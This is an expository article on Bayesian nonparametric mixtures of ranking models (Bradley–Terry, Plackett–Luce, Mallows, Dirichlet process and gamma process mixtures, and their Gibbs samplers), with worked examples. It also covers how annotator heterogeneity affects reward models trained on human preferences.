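# Bayesian nonparametric mixtures of ranking models and their use in learning rewards from annotators of unknown type

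## Ranking models, mixtures and the Dirichlet process

A ranking model is a probability distribution over the ways people might order a set of items, such as election candidates, degree programmes or responses from a language model. Statisticians fit these models to rankings, or to comparisons of two items at a time, to learn what a population prefers. A mixture of ranking models describes a population made up of several groups with different preferences. In a Bayesian nonparametric mixture, the number of groups has no fixed limit, and the analyst infers both the number of groups and their preferences from the data. A person who supplies rankings or comparisons is called a ranker, or an annotator when the items are language model responses. A group of rankers with the same preferences is called a type.

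An evenly split population shows most clearly why types matter. Suppose half of the rankers order three items A, B, C and the other half order them C, B, A. Each item then wins half of its comparisons against each other item, so a single model fitted to those comparisons rates all three equally. Those ratings would be right if the rankers were indifferent among the items, but every ranker has a preference.

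When the split is lopsided, the single ranking follows the larger group. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-item example in which the best single order is 1, 2, 3, 4. On average, a ranker agrees with that order on 5 of the 6 pairs. The same pairwise percentages could have come from a group of 90% who put item 1 first and item 4 last, and a group of 10% with the reverse order, 4, 3, 2, 1. With an order for each group, average agreement rises to 5.4 pairs. It reaches all 6 if the larger group is split again over items 2 and 3. The percentages therefore fit either two or three groups, so determining the number of groups will be harder than detecting that groups exist.

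Annotators can disagree without belonging to different types. *Bayesian Aggregation of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (Yi, Li and Liu, 2016) discusses 69 orthodontists who ranked treated cases in batches of twelve. In the fifteen experts' lists that the paper prints, the rank of one case ranges from second place to last place. The experts may have different opinions about good treatment, or some may be less reliable than others, and the model has to allow for both.

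### Three models of a single type

The Bradley–Terry model covers comparisons of two items. Each item i has a positive number w_i, its worth, and

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

If A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 3/5 and beats C with probability 3/4. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Doubling every worth changes nothing, so only ratios matter. It is often handier to work with the logarithm u_i = log w_i, which turns the formula into

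P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The Bradley–Terry model is simple because it strongly restricts the win probabilities. Ten items form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the model has to reproduce all 45 from nine free parameters. The main pattern this rules out, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, is cyclic preference, since no set of worths can make A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A. A population can easily show such a cycle even if each person in it is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally common types of people rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the population then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Fitting these preferences takes a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and three components are enough.

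The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The ranker picks a first item with probability proportional to its worth, then a second from those left by the same rule, and so on. If W is the sum of all the worths, a list r1, r2, …, rm has probability

P(r1, …, rm) = w(r1)/W × w(r2)/(W − w(r1)) × … × w(rm)/(W − w(r1) − … − w(r(m−1))).

If items A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, also describe the model as a race in which each item arrives after a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate equal to its worth, and the ranking is the order of arrival. Treating the waiting times as additional unknowns makes the worths easy to estimate.

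Plackett–Luce is based on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are available. The probabilities of the three orders that place A before B sum to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which matches the Bradley–Terry probability. This consistency is convenient but sometimes wrong. In the textbook counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If a blue bus that differs only in color is added, the axiom reduces the car's share from a half to a third, even though nothing about the car has changed.

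The Mallows model, from 1957, starts from a central ranking ρ and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it:

P(r) = exp(−θ d(r, ρ)) / Z(θ).

Here d is a distance between rankings, θ is the precision, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ d(r, ρ)) over all rankings r, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most common choice of d is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. For three items, one ranking is at distance 0 from ρ, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. With θ = 1, Z = 1 + 2e^(−1) + 2e^(−2) + e^(−3) ≈ 2.056, so the central ranking has probability 1/2.056 ≈ 0.486.

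*Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) describes a procedure for generating such rankings. It orders each pair of items independently at random, agreeing with the central order with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.73 when θ = 1. If the pairwise orders are all consistent with a single ranking, the procedure keeps that ranking. Otherwise it starts again with every pair.

The two examples side by side show how the families differ.

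| Order | Pairs out of order | Plackett–Luce, worths 3, 2, 1 | Mallows, centre A, B, C, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.167 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.250 | 0.179 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.100 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.067 | 0.024 |

Plackett–Luce makes the order B, A, C more likely than A, C, B, because A and B are closer in worth (3 to 2) than B and C are (2 to 1). Under Mallows the two orders are equally likely, since each is one swap from the central order. Plackett–Luce suits data in which strength of preference matters, for example when two items are nearly tied at the top and the rest are far behind. Mallows suits an analyst who wants a consensus order and a separate measure of how closely people keep to it. The generalized Mallows model, an extension from 1986, is slightly more flexible. *Efficient and accurate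 inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) explains that it has a separate precision for each position, so people can agree about the top of the list and differ more lower down.

Mallows models are also harder to compute with. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Z is a sum over all of them. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, note that Z does not depend on the central ranking if the distance ignores how the items are labelled, so it needs computing only once for each θ. Z has a closed formula for the Kendall distance but not for two other natural distances, the footrule (the sum of the absolute differences in rank) and Spearman's (the sum of the squared differences), which is why most earlier work used the Kendall distance. Vitelli and colleagues divide their precision by the number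 of items, so published precisions may not be directly comparable.

Rankers seldom give a complete ranking, which settles the order of every pair of items. They usually give a partial ranking, which settles only some pairs. A top-m ranking gives the first m places in order and leaves the rest open. For example, the Irish school-leavers whom Caron and colleagues study list up to ten degree programmes out of 533. A single comparison is the smallest partial ranking. Plackett–Luce handles top-m lists directly, because the product stops after m factors. Fitting a Mallows model to partial rankings requires either summing the probabilities of all the complete rankings compatible with each one, or treating the missing ranks as additional unknowns and filling them in at random during fitting, as Vitelli and colleagues do.

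### Finite mixtures

A finite mixture has K types, with K fixed before fitting. Type k has preference parameters φ_k (worths, or a central ranking with its precision) and makes up a share π_k of the population. If x_j stands for everything that ranker j supplied, then

P(x_j) = π_1 f(x_j | φ_1) + π_2 f(x_j | φ_2) + … + π_K f(x_j | φ_K),

where f is one of the ranking models above. An equivalent description has two steps: draw a type for the ranker according to the shares, then draw the rankings from that type's model.

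Each ranker has a single type, so f is the product of the probabilities of all that ranker's answers. Suppose there are two equally common types. The first gives A, B and C worths of 3, 2 and 1, and the second gives them worths of 1, 2 and 3. A ranker who prefers A to C belongs to the first type with probability 0.75. If the same ranker also prefers A to B and B to C, the three answers together have probability 0.3 under the first type and 0.033 under the second, and the probability of the first type rises to 0.9. If the three answers came from three different people, each person's type would have to be inferred from a single comparison.

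*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) observes that most studies still fit one model shared by all users, and that poor predictions of new votes may be a sign of several types of user. However, a mixture that predicts better has not necessarily found real groups. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, distinguishes mixtures whose components stand for actual subgroups of a population from mixtures used only as a flexible way of representing a complicated distribution. The formula is the same in both cases, and Green warns that it is tempting to interpret the group memberships even when the mixture was only a convenience.

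The analyst also has to choose K, the number of types. The usual method is to fit the model with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the version with the best score, which improves with fit and worsens with each extra parameter.

### The Dirichlet process mixture

The nonparametric alternative lets K go to infinity, with a prior on the shares that keeps the model manageable. The construction starts with a finite mixture in which the parameters of each type are drawn independently from a base distribution G0. The shares (π_1, …, π_K) have a Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior for proportions that sum to 1, with all K of its parameters equal to α/K. The positive number α is called the concentration.

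Now bring the rankers in one at a time. If n_k of the first i − 1 rankers belong to type k, averaging over the unknown shares gives ranker i a probability of

(n_k + α/K) / (i − 1 + α)

of joining type k. As K grows, the α/K becomes negligible for any type that already has members. Each empty type becomes very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability settles at α/(i − 1 + α). What remains is the Chinese restaurant rule: a new ranker joins an existing type with probability proportional to its size, or opens a new one with probability proportional to α. (In the usual telling, customers enter a restaurant with endless tables and prefer the crowded ones.) The limit is the Dirichlet process mixture, or infinite mixture. It has infinitely many types, of which any finite set of rankers occupies only some.

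The order of arrival turns out not to matter. Gershman and Blei (2012), in *A tutorial on Bayesian nonparametric models*, show that the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of its groups. With N rankers in d types of sizes n_1, …, n_d it is

α^d (n_1 − 1)! (n_2 − 1)! … (n_d − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + N − 1)].

For three rankers and α = 1, all three share a type with probability 1/3. Each of the three groupings that pair two rankers and leave the third alone has probability 1/6, as does the grouping in which all three have different types.

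A second construction produces the shares directly. Start with a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction, then break a random fraction off what is left, and continue for ever:

v_k ~ Beta(1, α), independently for k = 1, 2, 3, …
π_k = v_k (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_(k−1)).

With α = 1, the average lengths of the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few types account for nearly all rankers. Attaching a set of parameters drawn from G0 to each piece gives a draw from the Dirichlet process. This draw is a random distribution over preference parameters, concentrated on separate points. Rankers assigned to the same point form a type.

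How many types should one expect before seeing any data? Ranker i opens a new type with probability α/(α + i − 1), whatever happened earlier, so the expected number among N rankers is

E(number of types) = the sum of α/(α + i − 1) over i = 1 to N.

For α = 1 and N = 1000, the expected number of types is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. Teh's *Dirichlet Process* also gives a formula for the variance, from which the standard deviation is about 2.4. The expected number grows roughly logarithmically with N, reaching only 9.8 for ten thousand rankers. Changing α has much more effect. For a thousand rankers, the expected number is 1.7 when α = 0.1 and 27 when α = 5. An analyst who is unsure about α can put a prior on it and infer it with everything else.

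The infinite mixture therefore starts with a prior expectation that the number of types grows slowly as data are added and that the types are unequal in size. The data then revise this expectation. Teh recommends the model as a way to avoid choosing K, which he describes as fraught with difficulties. The analyst no longer has to fit a separate model for each candidate K, but this does not establish that the number of types the model infers is correct.

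### Expectation-maximization and Gibbs sampling

Fitting a mixture requires estimating both each ranker's type and each type's preferences. Either would be routine to estimate if the other were known. The two standard methods deal with this circularity in different ways.

Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the preferences and shares of K types. It computes the probability that each ranker belongs to each type, as in the calculation that ended at 0.9 above. Then it refits each type to all the rankers, weighting each one by that probability, and sets the type's share to its average weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but EM can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so people run it from several starting points. The result is a single best estimate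 for the chosen K. Guarantees are scarce, and *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* presented the first fast algorithm that provably learns a mixture of even two Mallows models only in 2014.

Gibbs sampling makes random draws where EM computes weights. It redraws a few unknowns at a time, given the current values of the rest. In an infinite mixture, the sampler removes one ranker from their type and randomly reassigns them. The probability of choosing an existing type is proportional to the number of rankers still in it times the probability of the ranker's answers under that type. The probability of choosing a new type is proportional to α times the average probability of those answers over G0.

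Suppose six rankers currently belong to a type with worths 3, 2, 1 for items A, B and C, three belong to a type with worths 1, 2, 3, and α = 1. The ranker being reassigned gave the order C, B, A. The first type has weight 6 × 1/15 = 0.4 and the second 3 × 1/3 = 1. If G0 treats the items alike, a new type has weight 1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.17. After dividing by the total, the ranker joins the first type with probability 0.26, joins the second with probability 0.64, and starts a new one with probability 0.11. Because the order of arrival does not matter, the sampler can treat each ranker in turn as the last to arrive. After reassigning every ranker, it redraws the preferences of each occupied type from the rankers now in it, then repeats the process.

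Types appear and vanish as the sampler runs. After enough sweeps, its states form a sample from the posterior distribution, and the share of sweeps with four occupied types estimates the probability that there are four. The label "type 2" may refer to different types in different sweeps, so a common summary is the co-clustering matrix, which shows how often each pair of rankers fell into the same type. Gershman and Blei note that such samplers need many iterations and that it is hard to tell when they have run long enough. They describe variational inference as usually faster, but without the samplers' guarantee of reaching the right answer. It searches a simpler family of distributions for the closest match to the posterior. Samplers for particular ranking models differ mainly in how they redraw the preferences.

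### The reward model as a Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models use the same mathematics when they train on human preferences. Annotators see a prompt x and two responses, and mark the one they prefer. A network called a reward model then learns to give each response a score r(x, y), and a further round of training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard assumption as

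P(y beats y′ given x) = e^(r(x, y)) / (e^(r(x, y)) + e^(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with worth e^r, so the reward is a log-worth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this model as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

A chess player's rating is estimated from many games, but a particular response may appear in one comparison and never again, so its log-worth has to be a function of the text. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, and attach a small layer that turns its internal summary of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into a single score, the reward. They then adjust the whole network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If they adjusted only the last layer, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two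 summaries. As with log-worths, only differences matter, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt changes no prediction.

The formula depends on the prompt and the two responses but not on the annotator, so the same function r is used for everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real data violate the model. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30% always prefer the longer. The best-fitting gap in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the short answer. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose the short answer 70% of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish a divided population from a hesitant one. In both cases, the further training pushes the language model towards short answers for everyone.

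## Infinite mixtures of Plackett–Luce models

In Gibbs sampling for a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, the awkward step is redrawing each type's worths. Every factor in the probability of a ranking divides by the total worth of the items still unranked, so each worth also appears in the denominators of other items' factors. No standard prior combines with those denominators to give a distribution that is easy to draw from. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, avoided this problem by treating a ranking as the result of a race in which each item arrives at a rate equal to its worth. Caron and colleagues then used that idea to build an infinite mixture for the Irish college applications.

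### Redrawing the worths

At any point in the race, let R be the total worth of the items that have not yet arrived. The wait until the next arrival is exponential with rate R, and the next arrival is item i with probability w_i/R, however long the wait was. The joint density of a wait Z followed by the arrival of item i is therefore

R e^(−RZ) × w_i/R = w_i e^(−RZ).

The denominator has cancelled. Integrating over Z gives w_i/R again, so adding the waits as extra unknowns leaves the ranking model unchanged.

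Since R is a sum of worths, e^(−RZ) is a product with one factor for each item still in the race. Over all stages and all rankers, the factors that involve item i come to

w_i^(n_i) e^(−w_i T_i),

where n_i is the number of lists that include item i and T_i is the total time item i spent in the race, added up over rankers. An item leaves a ranker's race when it arrives. If it is not on the list, it stays in until the last listed item has arrived.

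This expression has the form of a gamma distribution. Gamma(s, t), with shape s and rate t, has density proportional to w^(s−1) e^(−tw) and mean s/t. With M items and the prior Gamma(a/M, b) on each worth, the sampler alternates between two easy draws:

each wait ~ Exponential(total worth of the items that ranker has not yet listed)
w_i ~ Gamma(a/M + n_i, b + T_i).

Leaving the prior aside, the average new worth is n_i/T_i, the number of arrivals per unit of time in the race.

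Here is one update by hand. Three rankers each name their top two among the items A, B and C, giving the lists A, B; A, C; and B, A. The current worths are 3, 2 and 1, and the prior has a = 3 and b = 1, so each worth starts from Gamma(1, 1). The first wait has rate 6 for every ranker. The second has rate 3 if A has already arrived and rate 4 if B has. Suppose the draws are 0.1 and 0.4 for the first ranker, 0.3 and 0.2 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the third. Then:

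| Item | Lists that include it | Time in the race | New distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8 | Gamma(4, 1.8) | 2.22 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 | Gamma(3, 2.1) | 1.43 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Gamma(2, 2.4) | 0.83 |

The sampler draws a worth from each of these distributions, uses the new worths to redraw the six waits, and repeats. Paired comparisons are even simpler because each has only one wait. For items i and j, the sampler can draw the sum of these waits directly from a gamma distribution whose shape is the number of times the two were compared and whose rate is w_i + w_j.

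Expectation-maximization can use the same waits. It replaces each wait with its average, 1/R, and each worth with its most probable value, which is n_i/T_i under a flat prior. In the example, one round changes the worths from 3, 2, 1 to 4, 1.71, 0.71. Caron and Doucet show that this is the same algorithm Hunter published in 2004. Hunter's version did not use waits. He presented it as an MM (minorization–maximization) algorithm, which repeatedly maximizes a simpler function lying below the log-likelihood. For paired comparisons, the algorithm goes back to Zermelo. According to *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023), the usual choice for maximum-likelihood fitting is now Luce spectral ranking.

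Caron and Doucet treat only the waits between arrivals as unknown, rather than every item's arrival time, because this leaves less missing information to fill in and so makes both EM and the sampler converge faster. In their simulations, an earlier sampler that proposed new worths and then accepted or rejected them did reasonably well with many rankings but poorly with few.

Their analysis of the 2002 NASCAR season shows how the prior helps when data are scarce. Four of the 87 drivers came last in every race they entered. Maximum likelihood gives no finite log-worth for these drivers, and Hunter had to remove them. P. Jones entered only one race and finished fourth. Maximum likelihood gives Jones a log-worth of 2.74, far above the 0.67 of M. Martin, who averaged about twelfth place over 36 races. The Bayesian estimates are much more believable, at 0.11 for Jones (standard deviation 0.48)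 and 0.79 for Martin (standard deviation 0.17).

### Unboundedly many items

Irish applicants choose from a list of programmes that can grow after its first publication, and a bestseller list has new books on it most weeks. Caron and Teh (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric models for ranked data*, therefore let the number of items M go to infinity as well. The prior shape a/M shrinks to zero, which does no harm to an item that has appeared on some list, since its worth still has the distribution Gamma(n_i, b + T_i). An item that nobody has listed gets a worth of zero in the limit, but there are infinitely many such items, and their combined worth does not vanish. The sampler keeps track of it as a single number:

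pooled worth of all unseen items ~ Gamma(a, b + sum of all the waits).

With the same lists and waits as above, the worths of A, B and C now have means 1.67, 0.95 and 0.42, and the pooled worth has mean 3/2.4 = 1.25. If each worth equalled its mean, the next ranker would put a previously unlisted item first with probability 0.29, which is high, but only three people have been asked so far.

Caron and Teh identify the model underlying the limiting algorithm as a Plackett–Luce model whose worths come from a gamma process. The gamma process generates a random collection of infinitely many items, in which the expected number with worths between w and w + dw is a w^(−1) e^(−bw) dw. With a = 3 and b = 1, about 12 items on average have worths above 0.01 and about 26 have worths above 0.0001. The count keeps rising as the threshold falls, but the total worth is finite and has a Gamma(a, b) distribution.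 If the worths were instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, their sum would be infinite and the choice probabilities would be undefined.

Caron and Teh prove that, given the lists and the waits, the worths of the seen items are independent gamma variables and the unseen items form another gamma process. The updates above are therefore exact for this model. Since the data determine only the ratios between worths, b can stay fixed at 1.

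Dividing the worths in a gamma process by their total gives a draw from a Dirichlet process with concentration a. If each ranker named only a first choice, the choices would follow the Chinese restaurant rule, with items in place of types. A mixture of these models has one Dirichlet process over types and, within each type, another over items. The concentration α governs how many types there are, and a governs how widely the rankers within a type spread their choices.

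Caron and Teh applied the single-population model to the weekly top-20 lists of the *New York Times* from June 2008 to April 2012, letting worths drift from week to week. Over those 200 weeks, 916 hardcover novels and 249 paperback nonfiction titles appeared. The fitted model gives each book's worth over time and the probability that a book not yet seen enters at number one. Because worths in the model change smoothly, it does not easily capture the common case of a book that starts high and then fades. Caron and Teh addressed this by leaving each book out of the calculation until its first appearance.

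### Letting types share items

Caron and colleagues explain why giving each type its own independent gamma process does not work for a mixture. A gamma process picks its items at random from a continuous space, so two independent processes have no item in common. Each item then exists for only one type, and all the rankers who list it must belong to that type. The three lists in the example all contain A, so they would have to share a type whatever else they contained. Chains of shared items have the same effect. If one applicant lists law and medicine, a second medicine and nursing, and a third nursing and teaching, all three must share a type. With 53,757 applicants and 533 programmes, such chains would leave a few huge types.

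Types therefore need to share items while giving them different worths. Caron and colleagues use a construction that Pitt and Walker devised in 2005 for time series, and that Caron and Teh had used for the drifting worths of books. It starts from a common root, a gamma process that gives item i the worth w_0i. For each type k, the construction then draws a count and a worth:

u_ki ~ Poisson(φ w_0i)
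w_ki ~ Gamma(u_ki, b + φ), or 0 if u_ki = 0.

Each type also receives infinitely many items of its own from a new gamma process. Every type, taken alone, is still a gamma process with the original a and b, so all the updates for a single population still apply.

The parameter φ controls how closely types resemble the root. On average, w_ki is φ/(b + φ) times w_0i. With b = 1 and φ = 100 (a value of φ at the low end of the range that Caron and colleagues estimated for the Irish data), an item with a root worth of 0.5 has an average worth of 0.495 in each type, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An item with a root worth of 0.005 is missing from 61% of types. Under the prior, then, types agree roughly about the most popular items and differ mainly over niche ones. Caron and colleagues note that a large φ may also encourage more types, since similar rankings can then be placed in different types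 with little penalty.

The hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Teh and others introduced in 2006, solves the same problem by having all types share all of the infinitely many items. In the model described here, each type shares only finitely many items with the root, and the distribution of a single type is simpler.

### One sweep of the sampler

The unknowns are now the waits, the worths in the root and in each type, the counts that link them, every ranker's type, the shares of the types, and the parameters a, φ and α. Let J be the number of types that currently have members. One sweep goes through these steps:

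1. Redraw the total worth of the root and of each type from the prior, rescaling the individual worths to match, and then redraw the counts u_ki. The data say nothing about the totals, and redrawing them helps the sampler to move freely.
2. Redraw a and the pooled worths of the unseen items.
3. Redraw the root worth of each seen item from Gamma(u_1i + … + u_Ji, b + Jφ).
4. Redraw every wait, using the worths of the ranker's current type.
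5. Redraw each type's worths from Gamma(n_ki + u_ki, b + φ + T_ki), where n_ki and T_ki are the listings and the time in the race of item i among the current members of type k.
6. Redraw the shares and reassign the rankers to types.
7. Redraw α and φ.

The order of the sampler's steps matters because some steps average over unknowns that others hold fixed. Caron and colleagues warn that rearranging the steps can make the sampler draw from the wrong distribution.

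Step 5 shows how types borrow information from one another. The root acts like extra lists for type k, in which item i appeared u_ki times and spent time φ in the race. If worths total about 5, a ten-item list takes somewhat more than 2 units of time, so φ = 100 counts about as much as a few dozen rankers. The worths of a type with a thousand members therefore depend almost entirely on those members, while the worths of a type with ten members depend heavily on the root.

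In step 6, the sampler must choose each ranker's type from infinitely many. Caron and colleagues use slice sampling for this, because the method described earlier requires averaging the probability of a ranker's answers over the base distribution, and that average has no convenient formula here. The sampler first draws the shares of the occupied types, and the share left over for all the others, from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the sizes of the occupied types and α. For each ranker, it then draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and the share of the ranker's current type. The ranker can join only types whose shares exceed this threshold, and there are finitely many of them. To find them all, the sampler breaks pieces off the leftover share, as in the stick-breaking construction, until what remains is smaller than the lowest threshold. Each piece becomes a candidate type,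 with worths drawn from the root. The sampler then assigns each ranker to one of the types above their threshold, with probability proportional to the probability of the ranker's list under that type.

The ranker in the earlier example gave the order C, B, A, which has probability 1/15 under the first type and 1/3 under the second. Suppose the types' shares are 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 left over, and the ranker is currently in the second type. A threshold of 0.2 leaves only these two types open, and the ranker joins them with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. These probabilities don't depend on the shares, which affect only how often each type clears the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a new type could also be open. The sampler works without a cap on the number of types, so it avoids the approximation of cutting the infinite list short.

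An item can have worth zero in a type, and then no ranker who listed that item can join the type. The sampler therefore includes a move for items that no current member of a type has listed. It redraws the count and the worth together so that the item can drop out of the type or come back.

A sweep takes O(K·J·m·L) time. Here K is the number of distinct items on the lists (not the number of types, as it was for finite mixtures), J is the average number of occupied types, m is the length of a list and L is the number of rankers. For the Irish data, with up to 533 programmes, about 35 types, lists of ten and 53,757 applicants, the product is about 10 billion, and Caron and colleagues ran 20,000 sweeps. Processing the items in parallel removes the factor K and reduces the product to about 19 million.

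The most recent work keeps the waits and changes most of the rest. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, integrate the worths out when they reassign a ranker. Suppose the other members of a type have listed an item N times, while it spent time T in their races, and the prior on worths is Gamma(s, b). If the item spent time t in the new ranker's race, it contributes the factor

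((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(s + N)

to the weight of that type, multiplied by (s + N)/(b + T + t) if the ranker listed it. The weight of a new type follows by setting N and T to zero. The sampler therefore no longer has to guess the worths of a new type before a ranker can join it.

Santi and colleagues also replace the Dirichlet process with Gnedin's prior, under which the whole population has a finite but unknown number of types. With 1,000 rankers in four types, the next ranker has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to a new type under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, compared with about 1 in 70,000 under Gnedin's prior with its parameter at 0.5.

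A sampler that moves one ranker at a time can get stuck, because it must pass through many unlikely groupings to split a large type. Santi and colleagues add moves that pick two rankers and propose to split their type if they share one, or to merge their types if they do not. The sampler can still fail to converge. In simulations with 120 rankers and 160 items, they started two runs from different numbers of groups and checked whether the runs eventually agreed. When the groups differed only weakly, the runs agreed for 1 dataset in 16 if each ranker listed 16 items, and for 9 in 16 if each listed 64.

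They applied the method to 2,617 tumour samples, treating each as a ranker whose list contained its 500 most active genes out of 1,247. Using a mixture that groups only the samples, they found 12 types. This mixture needs 14,964 worths, one for each gene in each type, and took just under five hours to fit. Their preferred model also groups the genes and needs about a third as many worths.

### A finite mixture for comparison

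*Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data* (Mollica and Tardella, 2015) uses the same waits in a mixture with a fixed number of types and a fixed set of items. Every worth has a gamma prior, and the shares have a Dirichlet prior. The Gibbs sampler draws only waits, types, worths and shares, with no root and no slice sampling. In EM, each new worth is again arrivals divided by time in the race, with rankers weighted by their probabilities of belonging to the type. With flat priors, this reduces to the EM algorithm that Gormley and Murphy applied to the Irish applications in 2006. Mollica and Tardella start the Gibbs sampler from the EM estimate.

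The analyst still has to choose the number of types, and Mollica and Tardella compared several ways of doing so against the infinite mixture of Caron and colleagues. They simulated datasets of 1,000 rankers and six items, with between one and four equally common types, and cut some of the rankings short. To get a single number of types from the infinite mixture, they followed Caron and colleagues and picked the grouping visited by the sampler that was closest to the co-clustering matrix. The table gives the percentage of 100 datasets in which each method gave the true number. DIC, the deviance information criterion, uses a complexity penalty estimated from the posterior draws. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds the same penalty for each parameter, and this penalty grows with the number of rankers.

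| True number of types | DIC, 16% partial | BIC, 16% partial | Infinite, 16% partial | DIC, 70% partial | BIC, 70% partial | Infinite, 70% partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 96 | 97 | 91 | 97 | 95 | 90 |
| 3 | 91 | 93 | 88 | 95 | 92 | 63 |
| 4 | 81 | 66 | 50 | 72 | 55 | 37 |

The infinite mixture never found extra types when there was only one, but it did worst when there were several, especially with short lists. It erred in both directions. With four true types and 70% partial rankings, it found too few types in 25 datasets and too many in 38, while BIC found too few in 45 and never too many.

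The comparison somewhat favored the finite method. The data came from finite mixtures with equal shares, which is the model that method fits, whereas a Dirichlet process puts more prior weight on unequal shares and this one also allows for items beyond the six. Mollica and Tardella also tried six Bayesian criteria and recommended DIC after seeing these results. But most of the other criteria also did better than the infinite mixture when there were four types, so the choice of criterion does not explain the gap.

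On real data, the two methods disagreed in opposite directions. In a survey of 435 car buyers who ranked six features, the infinite mixture found a single type. DIC chose two types, with about 71% of buyers caring most about design and 29% caring most about price. BIC also chose one type, though narrowly. Mollica and Tardella have a good argument for two types. A single Plackett–Luce model gives a bad fit to how often each feature came first, while a two-type mixture gives a tolerable one.

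The second dataset was the 1980 election of the American Psychological Association, in which 15,449 voters ranked up to five candidates. The best finite mixture had 10 types by DIC and 5 by BIC, while the infinite mixture produced 86. There are only 205 ways to fill in such a ballot, so 86 types can hardly all be distinct bodies of opinion. Mollica and Tardella suggest that the infinite mixture may add small types to compensate where real rankings depart from the Plackett–Luce form.

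Mollica and Tardella's own 10-type model matched the ballots as a whole but clearly failed when they checked it separately on voters who had ranked one, two, three or all of the candidates. A third of the voters named only one candidate, and both mixtures assume that the length of a ballot is unrelated to the voter's type. When they fitted each length separately, the fit was satisfactory, with 1, 2, 3 and 7 types respectively. The single type among the one-name ballots was unavoidable, since first choices alone can't reveal more than one Plackett–Luce type.

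## Grouping items as well as rankers, and setting aside uninformative rankers

The infinite mixture produced 86 types for the American Psychological Association election, which suggests that such a model adds types when its assumptions fail. Two of those assumptions are doubtful in most data. The model assumes that every list reflects a preference, but some people rank carelessly or know nothing about the items. It also assumes that each type has a separate worth for every item, but even careful people may be indifferent among many of them. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (Johnson, Henderson and Boys, 2018) drops both assumptions. Its model, the Weighted Adapted Nested Dirichlet process mixture (WAND), is an infinite mixture of Plackett–Luce models that also groups the items within each type and estimates whether each ranker's list is informative.

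### Rankers who answer at random

Each ranker j has an indicator δ_j (w_i in the paper's notation), which is 1 if the ranker is informative and 0 if not. The weighted Plackett–Luce model raises every worth to the power δ_j. If the ranker considers M items and lists m of them, then

P(r1, …, rm | δ_j) = the product over t = 1 to m of w(r_t)^δ_j / (sum of w(i)^δ_j over the items i not yet listed).

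With δ_j = 1 this is the ordinary Plackett–Luce model. With δ_j = 0 every worth becomes 1, so at each stage all the remaining items are equally likely, and every possible list has the same probability:

1/M × 1/(M − 1) × … × 1/(M − m + 1) = (M − m)!/M!.

If a type has worths 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, an informative member gives the order C, B, A with probability 1/15, and an uninformative one gives it with probability 1/6. If the prior probability p that a ranker is informative is 0.5, the posterior probability is 0.29 after the order C, B, A and 0.67 after A, B, C. If p is 0.9, the posterior is still 0.78 after C, B, A. With so few items, the posterior depends heavily on p.

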